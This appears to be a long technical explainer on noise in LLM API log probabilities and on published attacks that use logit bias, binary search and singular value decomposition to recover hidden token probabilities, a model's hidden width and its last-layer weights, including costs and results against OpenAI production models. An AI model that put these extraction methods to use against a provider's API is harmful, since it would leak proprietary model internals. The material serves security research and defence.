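In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues name a second cause of run-to-run noise. Successive requests to a large service may go to GPUs with different hardware or software. They sent GPT-4.1 the one-letter prompt "x" repeatedly for two weeks in August 2025, and each token's logprob fluctuated around a steady average. They plot these fluctuations but don't give a standard deviation.

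Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on open models by running each one in 12 configurations (two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes), always picking the most likely token. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, the standard deviation of the top token's probability across configurations averaged about 0.002 to 0.005 in BF16 and 0.0003 to 0.0007 in FP16. These figures include differences between types of GPU, so they may overstate the noise from a service that runs on identical machines.

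An average of 0.005 or less may sound negligible, but it includes many tokens with a probability close to 1, where there is little room for change. For uncertain tokens, the difference can be much larger. In one of their BF16 examples, two configurations gave these probabilities at the same position:

| Token | First configuration | Second configuration |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |
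| need | 3.18% | 3.39% |
| 'm | 2.47% | 2.63% |
| 've | 0.49% | 0.52% |

The logprob gap between "know" and "have" is 0.125 in the first configuration and almost exactly 0 in the second. The other tokens also gain about 0.125 relative to "know". The simplest explanation is that only the logit of "know" changed, dropping by one BF16 step. This made "have" the most likely token, and the two texts diverged from there.

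The noise can therefore affect even users who receive only text at temperature 0. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, accuracy on a maths competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and 0 in FP32. Its answer length had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens in BF16. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gives much shorter answers, had a standard deviation in accuracy of 1.71 points.

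A model's weights and its arithmetic can use different number formats. Yuan and colleagues also wrote LayerCast, a program that stores weights in BF16 but does all the arithmetic in FP32. This makes the results more reproducible without doubling the memory needed for the weights.

Changing the software that runs a model can also shift its logprobs, and averaging repeated requests wouldn't remove this shift because it persists from one request to the next. In *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a user compared vLLM with the Transformers library on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model in BF16. The probabilities differed by 0.006 on average and by 0.089 at most, while the median difference was only 0.0001.

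### When repeating a query helps

Suppose a token's logit is 18.90 before the server rounds it to BF16. The nearest BF16 values are 18.875 and 19, and their midpoint is 18.9375, so the server rounds the logit down to 18.875. Without noise, it does this every time. The first response shows that the logit is between 18.8125 and 18.9375, and repeating the query doesn't narrow that range.

Now suppose that random noise changes the logit before the rounding, by an amount spread evenly between −0.0625 and 0.0625. The noisy logit is above 18.9375 in 20% of requests, and the server rounds it to 19. In the other 80% it rounds to 18.875. The average is

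0.8 × 18.875 + 0.2 × 19 = 18.90,

which is the true value. The noise lets the user recover a number that is finer than the grid, and engineers deliberately add noise to audio and images for the same reason, under the name of dithering. A single response has a standard deviation of 0.05 around the average, so 100 responses give a standard error of 0.005, and 2,500 give 0.001.

This works only if the noise is large enough to push the logit across a rounding boundary fairly often. The table shows where the average ends up for normally distributed noise of different sizes.

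| Standard deviation of the noise | Average of very many responses | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.875 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 18.875 | 0.025 |
| 0.03 | 18.888 | 0.012 |
| 0.0625 | 18.8997 | 0.0003 |

With noise of 0.01, the server returns 19 only about once in 11,000 requests, so averaging barely reduces the error. Averaging removes almost all of the error when the noise is half a step.

The noise also has to enter before the rounding. If the server rounds the logit to 18.875 before the noise enters, the average converges to 18.875, however many times the user repeats the query. For services with BF16 logits, at least some of the noise must enter before the rounding, because the errors in the hidden state do. The logprobs can't change unless at least one logit moves by a full step, so the fluctuations that Chauvin and colleagues saw in GPT-4.1 suggest that its noise crosses rounding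 boundaries. This assumes that its logits are in BF16, as Zhang and colleagues inferred. The noise may still be too small for some tokens.

Averaging repeated requests also requires the noise to differ between them. A provider that stores its responses could return the same numbers again, and requests sent at the same moment may share a batch or a machine. Spreading requests over hours or days should vary the noise more. Even then, the average converges to the typical output of that provider's hardware and software, which may differ from the result of exact arithmetic.

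The user doesn't see the logit itself, so they have to average the difference between it and a reference token's logit. Taking the difference cancels ln Z, which also changes from one response to the next, but the reference logit has its own rounding error. Averaging doesn't remove this error if noise rarely moves the reference logit across a rounding boundary.

Truncation also biases the averages for tokens near the bottom of the top-k list. Noise moves these tokens in and out of the list, and a token appears mainly when noise has raised its logit, so averaging only the responses that include it gives a value that is too high. When a token is missing from a response, Chauvin and colleagues fill in the lowest logprob in that response, since the missing one can't be higher. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the true value may be far lower. The remaining bias matters less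 for their purpose because they compare two sets of responses that have the same bias.

### Why quantized weights don't hide a model's width

Carlini and colleagues tested in 2024 whether quantizing a model's weights makes it harder to extract. They ran their attack on Llama-7B with 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit weights, using the quantization tool bitsandbytes and complete logit vectors. The attack found the same hidden dimension at each precision, with the same number of queries.

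The paper suggests that quantization changes the logits too little to matter, since it generally has little effect on a model's performance. Quantization also doesn't matter because logits computed from rounded weights are still the product of W and a hidden state with d entries, even if the values in both change. This holds whether or not the tool also quantized W itself, which the paper doesn't specify. Rounding the logits is different because it adds an error to each of the v logits after the multiplication.

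A toy model with d = 1 and v = 3 shows the difference. Its W has entries 1.1, 2.3 and −0.7, and the table lists the three logits for two hidden states.

| | Hidden state 1 | Hidden state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 1.1, 2.3, −0.7 | 2.2, 4.6, −1.4 |
| Weights rounded to the nearest half | 1, 2.5, −0.5 | 2, 5, −1 |
| Logits rounded to the nearest half | 1, 2.5, −0.5 | 2, 4.5, −1.5 |

Without rounding, doubling the hidden state doubles every logit, so all the logit vectors lie on one line through the origin and an observer can tell that d = 1. Rounding the weights changes the direction of the line, but the logits still double. If the logits are rounded, they no longer double exactly, because 4.5 isn't twice 2.5. The two vectors then don't lie on one line through the origin, and someone who simply counted dimensions would conclude that d = 2. In a real model, the rounding errors are usually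 small compared with the logits, so the true dimensions can still be distinguished from the errors, which is the idea behind numerical rank.

Quantized weights might even help an attacker. The attack recovers W only up to a change of coordinates, so infinitely many matrices fit the logits equally well. But a 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, and Carlini and colleagues point out that in principle only one of the matching matrices would have all its entries among those values. Finding it could give the attacker a nearly exact copy of W. The search is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case, but they note that particular cases may be easy.

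## Recovering hidden probabilities with logit bias

A top-k list omits most of the vocabulary, but in the APIs that researchers studied in 2023 and early 2024, a user could move any omitted token into the list by adding a logit bias. The user could then read the token's logprob and correct for the bias. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary recovered the full distribution for a prompt, though it took more queries than an untruncated output would have.

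### Comparing with a reference token

Subtracting the bias from a token's new logprob does not recover the original, because a bias on one token changes every token's logprob. In the six-token model, E has a logit of −2 and a logprob of −4.456. If the user adds 5 to E's logit, it becomes 3, and the softmax total Z rises from 11.660 to 31.611. A k = 2 response then lists E at −0.4535 and A at −1.4535. Subtracting 5 from E's new logprob gives −5.4535, which is about 1 too low because ln Z rose by about 1.

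Carlini and colleagues cancel ln Z with a reference token R, usually the most likely token, which stays in the list without any bias. Suppose the user adds a bias of β to token i, and the new total is Z′. The returned logprobs are

y_R = z_R − ln Z′

yᵢ = zᵢ + β − ln Z′.

Subtracting the second line from the first removes ln Z′ and leaves y_R − yᵢ = z_R − zᵢ − β, so

z_R − zᵢ = y_R − yᵢ + β.

With A as the reference and E as token i, this gives −1.4535 + 0.4535 + 5 = 4, which is the true gap between their logits of 2 and −2. A request without bias returns a logprob of −0.456 for A, so E's original logprob is −0.456 − 4 = −4.456. The formula printed in the paper subtracts the bias, which would give −6 here and make E more likely than A. But the plus sign follows from the paper's own expression for the biased logprob, and Finlayson and colleagues derive the same result.

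The reference token takes one place in the list, so each query reveals k − 1 new logits. With k = 5 and a vocabulary of v = 100,000 tokens, recovering the full distribution takes 25,000 queries. The size of the bias hardly matters as long as it lifts the chosen tokens above the others. Even with a bias of 100, the reference token A would have a logprob of about −96, and FP32 numbers of that size are only 0.000008 apart, so rounding adds little error.

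Someone who needs full distributions for many prompts can save money by collecting several from each query. Carlini and colleagues give one token a large bias and four others a slightly smaller one. The model then outputs the first token repeatedly, and the top-5 list at each position includes the other four. A reply of m tokens reveals four logits for each of m different prefixes. GPT-3.5 Turbo added about seven tokens of overhead to every query, so longer replies use fewer tokens per logit, falling from 2.25 at m = 1 to 0.27 at m = 100.

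Run-to-run noise complicates these methods because the user combines values from thousands of responses. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API returned different outputs for identical queries, and they treat such an API as n fixed versions of the model, with each response coming from one of them. They leave two unbiased tokens in each top-k list. The bias doesn't affect the gap between these tokens' log-probabilities, so if the gap is 1.000 in some responses and 1.003 in others, the user can sort the responses by version and combine only those that match. This method recovers only k − 2 logits per query and requires about n times as many queries.

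Sorting works if each of the provider's machines gives its own stable results. If the noise varies with the batch size, as Thinking Machines argues, there may be too many versions to sort. Coarse logits would also make versions harder to tell apart, since gaps between BF16 logits are often multiples of 0.125 and two versions could easily have the same gap.

### Reading k values per query

A user can also do without the reference token and bias k tokens at once. Let pᵢ′ be the returned probability of a biased token and S the sum of all k of them. The unbiased tokens then hold the remaining 1 − S. To undo the bias, the user divides each biased probability by e^β and rescales everything to sum to 1:

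pᵢ = pᵢ′e^−β / (1 − S + Se^−β).

If the user adds 7 to the logits of both E and F, the k = 2 response lists log probabilities of −0.368 for E and −1.368 for F, which are probabilities of 0.692 and 0.255. The other four tokens share 0.0535. Dividing the probabilities of E and F by e⁷ = 1,097 removes the bias and gives 0.00063 and 0.00023, which brings the total for all six tokens to 0.0544. Dividing by this total gives 0.0116 for E and 0.0043 for F, the same as in the original model.

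This calculation loses precision when it subtracts S from 1. The bias has to be large enough to bring hidden tokens into the list, but those tokens then take nearly all the probability, so S is almost 1 and small rounding errors in S become large relative errors in 1 − S. This is known as catastrophic cancellation. With a bias of 20 in the example, 1 − S is 0.00000013, while the FP32 numbers just below 1 are 0.00000006 apart. Rounding the two returned logprobs to FP32 can then change the estimates by up to about a fifth. With a bias of 100, 1 − S is around 10⁻⁴², and the calculation returns only rounding error. The reference-token method avoids this problem because it doesn't use 1 − S.

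A moderate bias would work, but the user doesn't know in advance how far each token is from the top. Carlini and colleagues mention a program, openlogprobs, that starts with a small bias and raises it only for tokens that haven't appeared yet. Their own version also had to repeat queries with different biases. At k = 5, it needed 0.64 queries per logit instead of the theoretical 0.2. The reference-token method needed 0.25 and gave more precise results. Finlayson and colleagues also found the k-value method unstable and fixed it by giving up one place in the list.

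### When the API returns only the top logprob

If an API returns one logprob but allows a large bias, the user can lift each token to first place and apply the same formula with k = 1. Carlini and colleagues also consider a much stricter API that allows only biases of 0 and −1. These biases can't lift a hidden token to the top, but lowering a hidden token's logit reduces Z slightly, which raises the top token's logprob.

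Suppose the hidden token has probability p. Lowering its logit by 1 divides its exponential by e, so Z shrinks by a fraction (1 − 1/e)p, or 0.632p. If the top logprob goes from y to y′, then

p = (1 − e^(y − y′)) / (1 − 1/e).

Lowering E's logit by 1 raises A's logprob by 0.00736, from −0.45619 to −0.44883. Applying the formula to this rise gives a probability of 0.0116 for E, which is correct.

For rarer tokens, the rise is tiny. A token with a probability of one in a million raises the top logprob by about 0.00000063. If the top logprob is near −0.1, neighbouring FP32 values are 0.0000000075 apart, so the rise is about 85 steps and rounding adds an error of about 1%. For a token with a probability of one in 100 million, the rise is less than one step and may not show up. If the API returned its logprobs in BF16, the step near −0.1 would be 0.00049, nearly 800 times larger than even the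 one-in-a-million token's rise.

Noise makes this worse. If an API were as noisy as the BF16 models that Yuan and colleagues tested, a user would have to average at least ten million repeated queries just to reduce the noise to the size of a one-in-a-million token's effect.

### Using text alone

An API that returns no logprobs still reveals which token has the highest logit, because that is the token the server picks at temperature 0. Morris and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues both use this to measure logits. If the user adds a bias to E and the server returns E, the bias was larger than the gap between E and the top token. If the server still returns A, it was smaller. The user can then find the gap by binary search, trying the middle of the remaining range each time. For E, where the true gap is 4, the search begins like this:

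| Bias added to E | Token returned | Possible range of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | E | 0 to 50 |
| 25 | E | 0 to 25 |
| 12.5 | E | 0 to 12.5 |
| 6.25 | E | 0 to 6.25 |
| 3.125 | A | 3.125 to 6.25 |
| 4.688 | E | 3.125 to 4.688 |
| 3.906 | A | 3.906 to 4.688 |

After 27 queries the range is narrower than 0.000001. A user who has every token's gap g can compute e^−g for each token and divide each result by their sum. This gives all v probabilities from an API that returns only text.

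For rare tokens, a binary search for the logit bias that makes the token the most likely one takes far fewer queries than sampling. Ten steps narrow the gap between the token's logit and the top token's to a range of 0.1, which fixes the ratio of their probabilities to within about 5%. Sampling needs about 100 million draws to estimate a one-in-a-million probability to within 10%. Morris and colleagues tested the search on a simulated API running Llama 2, and it produced useful logits with fewer queries than sampling did.

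Noise throws the search off by only roughly the size of the noise, because the server can give a wrong answer only when the bias is close enough to the gap for noise to change the result. The range of the bias is a stricter limit. If the maximum is 100, the search can't reach a token whose logit is more than 100 below the top, unless the user also lowers the top tokens. Carlini and colleagues found that for most models, lowering the top tokens wasn't necessary with the prompts they used.

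The main drawback is the number of queries, since the user has to repeat the search for every token. Carlini and colleagues reduce it by adding a bias to many tokens in the same query. Suppose the user adds 1.5 to C, 2.5 to D and 4.5 to E. The new logits are 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5, so E beats A's 2 and the server returns E. This shows that E's biased logit is at least as high as everyone else's:

- A's logit is at most 4.5 above E's.
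- C's logit is at most 3 above E's.
- D's logit is at most 2 above E's.

It also sets limits for B and F, so one answer gives five inequalities instead of one. The inequalities can be chained. If C is at most 3 above E, and a later query shows E is at most 1 above F, then C is at most 4 above F. After each query, a program computes the tightest range for every token from all the answers so far.

Carlini and colleagues got better results by choosing biases that give each token a roughly equal chance of being the top token than by aiming each token at the middle of its current range. Aiming at the middle makes tokens with wide ranges come out on top too often, so the answers become predictable.

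### How few queries could be enough

No text-only method can reduce the number of queries indefinitely, because each answer contains a limited amount of information. The server returns one of v tokens, so an answer holds at most log₂(v) bits, or 16.6 bits for v = 100,000. If each logit could be anywhere in a range of width β_max and the user wants it to within ε, each logit takes log₂(β_max/ε) bits. For all v logits, Carlini and colleagues conclude that the user needs at least

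v log₂(β_max/ε) / log₂(v)

queries. OpenAI's API allowed a bias on at most 300 tokens per query, which lowers the limit to log₂(300) = 8.2 bits per answer if the user wants to learn about only those tokens. By this formula, recovering logits to 18 bits takes at least 3.0 queries per logit. The best text-only method needed 3.7, so there was little room for improvement.

The bound assumes that the logits are independent and spread evenly over the range. Real logits tend to cluster, which makes them easier to guess, and about d of them determine the rest, as the next section explains. A method that used either fact could beat the bound.

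APIs that return logprobs aren't subject to this limit. Five 32-bit logprobs hold up to 160 bits, about ten times as much as the identity of one token.

### Precision and cost in 2024

Carlini and colleagues compared their methods by the average number of bits that matched between the recovered and true logits. Each additional matching bit halves the error. The last column of the table shows their query counts multiplied by a vocabulary of 100,000.

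| Method | API returns | Bits of precision | Queries per logit | Queries for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token | top 5 logprobs | 23.0 | 0.25 | 25,000 |
| k values per query | top 5 logprobs | 11.5 | 0.64 | 64,000 |
| Small change in the top logprob | top logprob | 6.1 | 1.0 | 100,000 |
| Binary search, one token at a time | text | 7.2 | 10.0 | 1,000,000 |
| Many tokens at once, middle of each range | text | 15.7 | 5.4 | 540,000 |
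| Many tokens at once, equal chances | text | 18.0 | 3.7 | 370,000 |

The reference-token method needs the fewest queries and is the most precise. Without logprobs, the best method takes about 15 times as many queries, but it is still more precise than two of the methods that use logprobs. Withholding logprobs therefore mainly raised the number of queries needed. These precision figures measure how closely each method reproduces the logits that the server uses. If the server has already rounded those logits to BF16, a method with 23 bits of precision would only reproduce the rounded values more exactly.

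Finlayson and colleagues estimated how many API calls it would take to recover a full distribution from a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a vocabulary of v = 100,000 tokens and an API that returns the top k = 5 logprobs. The k-value method would take 20,000 calls, and a method that uses a reference token would take 25,000. If the API switched between four versions of the model, recovery would take 133,000. Without logprobs, recovering the distribution to a precision of 0.000001 would take 800,000 calls.

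The estimate of 800,000 calls appears too low for the method described. It equals 100,000 × 8, where 8 is the base-10 logarithm of 100/0.000001. Binary search halves the range each time, so the logarithm should be base 2, which gives about 2.7 million calls. The equal-chances method needs only about 370,000 queries, for slightly lower precision. The estimate of 800,000 is therefore the right order of magnitude for text-only recovery, though it matches neither method.

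After collecting d full distributions from a model, a user can calculate each further distribution from the same model using only about d of its values. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this reduces the number of API calls per distribution from 20,000 to about 800.

### What still works

After Carlini and colleagues reported the most efficient way to recover hidden probabilities, OpenAI changed its API so that logit bias no longer affects the top logprobs it returns. The three methods that read logprobs need the bias to appear in the response, so they no longer work on OpenAI's API. Binary search still works in principle wherever users can set a bias, because the bias still changes which token the server picks.

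A user may also be able to read a token's logprob directly if the server computes logprobs before adding the bias and always includes the drawn token's logprob, as vLLM does by default. Adding 100 to F's logit would force the server to draw F, and the response should then show F's original logprob of −5.456. This would take one query per token and no arithmetic. OpenAI blocks this method for tokens outside the top 20 by returning a placeholder of −9999.

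### Measuring calibration with one query per question

Reconstructing probabilities takes many queries because each answer reveals little. But estimating an average over many prompts may not require knowing any individual probability. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest et al., 2026) applies this idea to yes-or-no questions, checking a model's calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy) with one biased query per question.

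A logit bias lets a user test whether the model's probability for an answer reaches a chosen threshold. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, then at temperature 0 and without a bias, the server returns "yes" when the model's probability of "yes" is at least 0.5. To move this threshold to t, the user adds −ln(t/(1 − t)) to the logit of "yes". For t = 0.8, the bias is −1.386, and the server returns "yes" only if the model's original probability of "yes" was at least 0.8.

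Binary search could find each probability with several such queries. Plaud and colleagues instead divide the questions into groups and give each group a different threshold. Suppose the model's probability of yes is at least 0.8 for 40% of the questions in one group and at least 0.9 for 30% of those in another. If the groups are random samples, the probability is between 0.8 and 0.9 for about 10% of all questions. The user also knows the correct answers. Suppose questions that reach the threshold and whose correct answer is yes make up 35% of the first group and 27.5% of the second. Then about 7.5% of all questions are in this range and have yes as the correct answer. The model gave yes a probability of about 0.85 on the questions in this range, but yes was correct for only about 75% of them, so the model was overconfident.

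Adding up the mismatches over all the ranges, weighted by the share of questions in each, gives an estimate of the calibration error. With only one bit per question, the estimate improves more slowly as the number of questions grows than it would with the probabilities themselves. With 32 times as many questions, the upper bound on the mean squared error falls by a factor of 4, compared with about 10 for someone who sees the probabilities. Plaud and colleagues found similar rates in simulations with a perfectly calibrated model, but they leave open whether a better one-bit method exists.

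They then tested the method on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, behind a simulated API that hid the probabilities. They took questions from BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam whose questions they split into yes-or-no ones. With one query per question, their estimate of the calibration error was much closer to the value computed from the real probabilities than one based on the model's stated confidence. Recovering each logit gap by repeated biased queries took about 4 to 5 queries per question to reach similar accuracy.

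A similar approach can estimate the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's probability of yes and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). For each question, the user draws a threshold T at random between 0 and 1. If the correct answer is yes but the model's probability of yes is below T, the question scores 2(1 − T). If the correct answer is no and the probability is at least T, it scores 2T. Otherwise it scores 0. If the correct answer is yes and the model's probability is 0.7, for example, T is above 0.7 in 30% of draws, and the score in those draws averages 0.3. The average over all draws is therefore 0.09, which equals (1 − 0.7)².

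With 1,000 questions, the random thresholds add noise with a standard deviation of at most 0.018. Log-loss, the average of −ln p for the correct answer, is harder to estimate because a single confident mistake can add a lot of noise. Plaud and colleagues reduce this noise by drawing more of the thresholds near 0 and 1.

The same kind of query can help correct a badly calibrated model. Temperature scaling divides the gap between the yes and no logits by a single number, chosen to minimize the log-loss on a set of questions with known answers. With about 1,000 original questions and one query per yes-or-no item, Plaud and colleagues achieved on average over 98% of the improvement they got with full access to the probabilities. Recovering the logits first gave a similar result but took about 5 to 6 queries per item. The user can then set the API's temperature to the fitted number so that the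 model's sampled answers are better calibrated.

These tests didn't involve a commercial service, where run-to-run noise could change some answers close to a threshold. The method also requires an API that still accepts a logit bias and a prompt that reliably limits the model to two single-token answers.

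## Inferring a model's width and last layer

A model's width is its hidden dimension, d, which most commercial providers keep secret. But all v logits at each step are computed from only d numbers, so anyone who collects enough logits, for example with the logit-bias methods above, can find d by counting the dimensions that the logit vectors span. They can also recover most of the last layer's weights from the same data.

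### Why the logits have only d dimensions

The logits are the product of the last layer's matrix, W, and the hidden state. Take a tiny model with d = 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, whose rows in W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts might give these logits:

| Hidden state | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C | Logit of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
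| (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

C's logit is always A's plus B's, and D's is always twice A's minus B's. Someone who sees only the logits can find these two rules and conclude that two numbers determine all four logits. Likewise, the third row of logits is twice the first plus the second. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of its rows needed to produce all the others by scaling and adding, so these logits have rank 2.

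In the general proof, the logit vectors for n prompts form the columns of a matrix Q. Then Q = WH, where the columns of H are the n hidden states. Each column of Q is a sum of W's d columns, weighted by the entries of one hidden state, so Q has rank at most d. The rank is exactly d if W and H both have rank d, which requires at least d prompts. Carlini and colleagues consider a lower rank very unlikely given enough prompts, since the model's hidden states would all have to lie in a space with fewer than d dimensions.

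This restriction is called the softmax bottleneck. It also applies to logprobs, because subtracting ln Z from every logit at a step adds at most one dimension, which a user can remove by subtracting a reference token's logprob from the others.

A user can measure the width with only part of the vocabulary, as long as the tokens are the same for every prompt. Deleting rows from Q leaves the rank at d if more than d tokens remain, except in rare cases. With d = 4,096 and v = 100,000, a user could collect logits for 4,200 tokens on each of 4,200 prompts, for a total of 17.6 million logits instead of 420 million.

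### Telling real dimensions from rounding errors

Rounding breaks the exact linear relationships between logits, so in practice Q almost always has full rank. To find d, researchers use singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds perpendicular directions in the data and orders them by strength, called their singular values. Only the first d singular values would be positive if there were no rounding errors. Rounding makes the rest small but not zero, so researchers estimate d by the numerical rank, which is the number of singular values before the sharp drop. Carlini and colleagues place the drop where the ratio between neighbouring singular values is largest.

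They show this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with d = 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, the singular values show no drop, because each prompt adds a new direction. With more, the number of large singular values stays at 2,048. Finlayson and colleagues use this as a stopping rule, adding prompts until there are 100 more prompts than the rank.

How weak can a direction be before rounding hides it? Suppose the server rounds logits to multiples of 0.125, as BF16 does for values between 16 and 32. As an illustration, assume that the rounding errors are independent and spread evenly over the step. Their standard deviation is then the step divided by √12, or 0.036. A matrix of such errors with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns has a largest singular value of about

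0.036 × (√5,000 + √5,000) = 5.1.

Directions with singular values below about 5 are therefore lost among the errors.

Even with this limit, SVD can detect effects much smaller than the rounding step. A direction with a singular value of 5 changes a typical entry of the matrix by only 5/5,000 = 0.001, which is 1/125 of the rounding step. It is detectable because it follows one pattern across 25 million entries, while the rounding errors mostly cancel out. With 20,000 prompts and 20,000 tokens, the smallest detectable change falls to about 0.0005 per entry. Real errors aren't fully independent, since two prompts with nearly the same logits will round in nearly the same way, so the true limit may be higher.

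GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with public weights, has a hidden dimension of 768, but Carlini and colleagues measured 757. When they looked directly at the model's hidden states for 10,000 queries, they again found only 757 dimensions at the default precision. In 64-bit arithmetic all 768 appeared, but the smallest dozen or so singular values were far below the others. The method had correctly counted the dimensions that the model uses to any noticeable degree. Because it can miss very weak dimensions, a numerical rank is safer to read as a lower limit on the hidden dimension than as its exact value.

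Most models normalize the hidden state just before the last layer, using either LayerNorm or RMSNorm, and a precise count can reveal which one. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the hidden state's entries, which removes one dimension, then usually adds a fixed bias vector, which restores that dimension. If an attacker subtracts the average logit vector from every column of Q, the bias cancels and the rank falls to d − 1. With RMSNorm the rank stays at d, because RMSNorm doesn't subtract an average from the hidden state.

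Carlini and colleagues could tell the two apart from the logits of GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models. The test always worked in 32-bit precision, and it worked at lower precision after small adjustments to the calculation. They also saw the drop by one in logprobs from two OpenAI models, ada and babbage. To check for false positives, they tested Gopher-7B, a Google DeepMind model that uses RMSNorm with biases, and found no drop.

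### What researchers recovered in 2024

Carlini and colleagues first tested their attack on six open models, using complete logit vectors.

| Model | True width | Measured width | Error in the last layer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 0.00004 |
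| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 0.00005 |

The last column gives the root-mean-square difference between recovered and true weights, after the best possible change of coordinates. A randomly initialized matrix would have an error of about 0.02, which is 33 to 667 times the errors in that column.

With OpenAI's permission, they then attacked five of its production models through the public API, using the reference-token method to read four new logits per output token.

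| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer | Error in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | not attempted |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | not attempted |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | not attempted |

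OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 widths. The researchers didn't recover the last layer of the three newer models, to keep those weights secure. Finding the width took fewer than 2 million queries for ada and fewer than 40 million for each GPT-3.5 model.

Finlayson and colleagues, working separately, did publish an estimated width of 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They plotted the singular values of outputs from open models and saw a clear drop at each model's known width d, so they estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width from the position of the drop in its own plot. OpenAI has not published a figure that confirms this. LLaMA 7B has the same width, so it is plausible that GPT-3.5 Turbo is fairly small, but width alone doesn't determine a model's size.

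These results describe the APIs of early 2024, before OpenAI and Google restricted them in response to the attack.

### What no number of queries can determine

The attack on the last layer uses the same SVD as the attack on the width. The first d directions, scaled by their singular values, form a v × d matrix equal to WG, where G is an unknown invertible d × d matrix.

The logits aren't enough to determine G, because a change in W can cancel a change in the hidden states. In the tiny model with four tokens, doubling every entry of W and halving every hidden state gives the same logits. More generally, a model with last layer WG and hidden states G⁻¹h has the same logits as the original, since WGG⁻¹h = Wh.

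For LLaMA 7B, W has 32,000 × 4,096 = 131 million entries and G has 4,096² = 16.8 million. The attack therefore leaves 13% of the numbers in W undetermined.

An attacker can use the normalization layer to narrow down G. RMSNorm rescales every hidden state to a standard length before applying learned weights, so most choices of G would give hidden states that no such layer could produce. Carlini and colleagues show that this is in principle enough to recover W up to an orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection), which leaves about d²/2 numbers unknown, or 8.4 million for LLaMA 7B. Their efficient algorithm recovers W only up to an arbitrary G, and going further takes far more computation.

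They also prove that nobody can remove the remaining rotation by querying the model. The proof constructs a second model with different weights and identical outputs:

1. Rotate the output of every layer by the same orthogonal matrix, so that the hidden states rotate too.
2. Adjust the input weights of every layer to undo the rotation before the layer does its work.
3. Adjust W to undo the rotation at the end.

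Normalization doesn't interfere, because rotating a vector leaves its length unchanged. For LayerNorm, the rotation must also be compatible with subtracting the average, which rules out some rotations but leaves many. The two models give the same logits for every prompt, so no one can tell them apart by querying them.

The recovered layer, WG, is useful for analysis even when G is unknown. Someone who has it can take about d logits from any later step and solve for the hidden state in the coordinates set by G. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical harm from this, but suggested that it might strengthen other attacks or show whether a provider's fine-tuning service changes the last layer.

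### Beyond the last layer

The attack recovers only the last layer because the layers before it are nonlinear, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it. An attacker can instead train a replacement for those layers. Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025) did this in *Clone What You Can't Steal*, recovering the last layer from leaked logits and then using distillation to train a student model.

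The attacker doesn't need to know the matrix G for this plan, since the student can learn to produce hidden states in whatever coordinates the recovered layer uses. However, distillation trains the student only to match the original's outputs. Many different sets of inner weights could do that about equally well, so successfully copying the model's behaviour would not show that the attacker had found the original weights.

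In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found a different kind of low rank in a matrix with one row for each prompt and one column for each combination of a continuation and a next token. Each entry is the logit of that token after the prompt and the continuation. The softmax bottleneck limits the rank for any single continuation but not across many continuations, because each one passes through all the nonlinear layers.

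They nevertheless found that such matrices are close to low rank in a range of language models. They could also generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's logits for unrelated prompts. This suggests that a model's outputs have more exploitable structure than the last layer explains. But the rank is only approximate, and unlike the rank of Q, it doesn't correspond to a number in the architecture.

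### Measuring width from one logprob per step

The 2024 attacks needed logit bias to see the same tokens for every prompt. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents NightVision, an attack that works without logit bias on an API that returns only the drawn token and its logprob. The attacker can't choose which token to see, so they have to draw from each prompt repeatedly until enough of the same tokens have come up for every prompt. Ellis and colleagues call these shared tokens the common set.

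The attack on width has four steps:

1. Search for prompts after which almost any token could follow. Strings of five random characters from different scripts, emoji and mathematical symbols work well, because the model has rarely seen anything like them.
2. Draw up to a million tokens from each of 20,000 such prompts at temperature 2, and record each token's logprob.
3. Arrange the logprobs in a table of prompts and tokens. Repeatedly delete the row or column with the largest share of gaps until none remain.
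4. Find the numerical rank of the remaining table and round it up to a multiple of 128, since most models have such widths.

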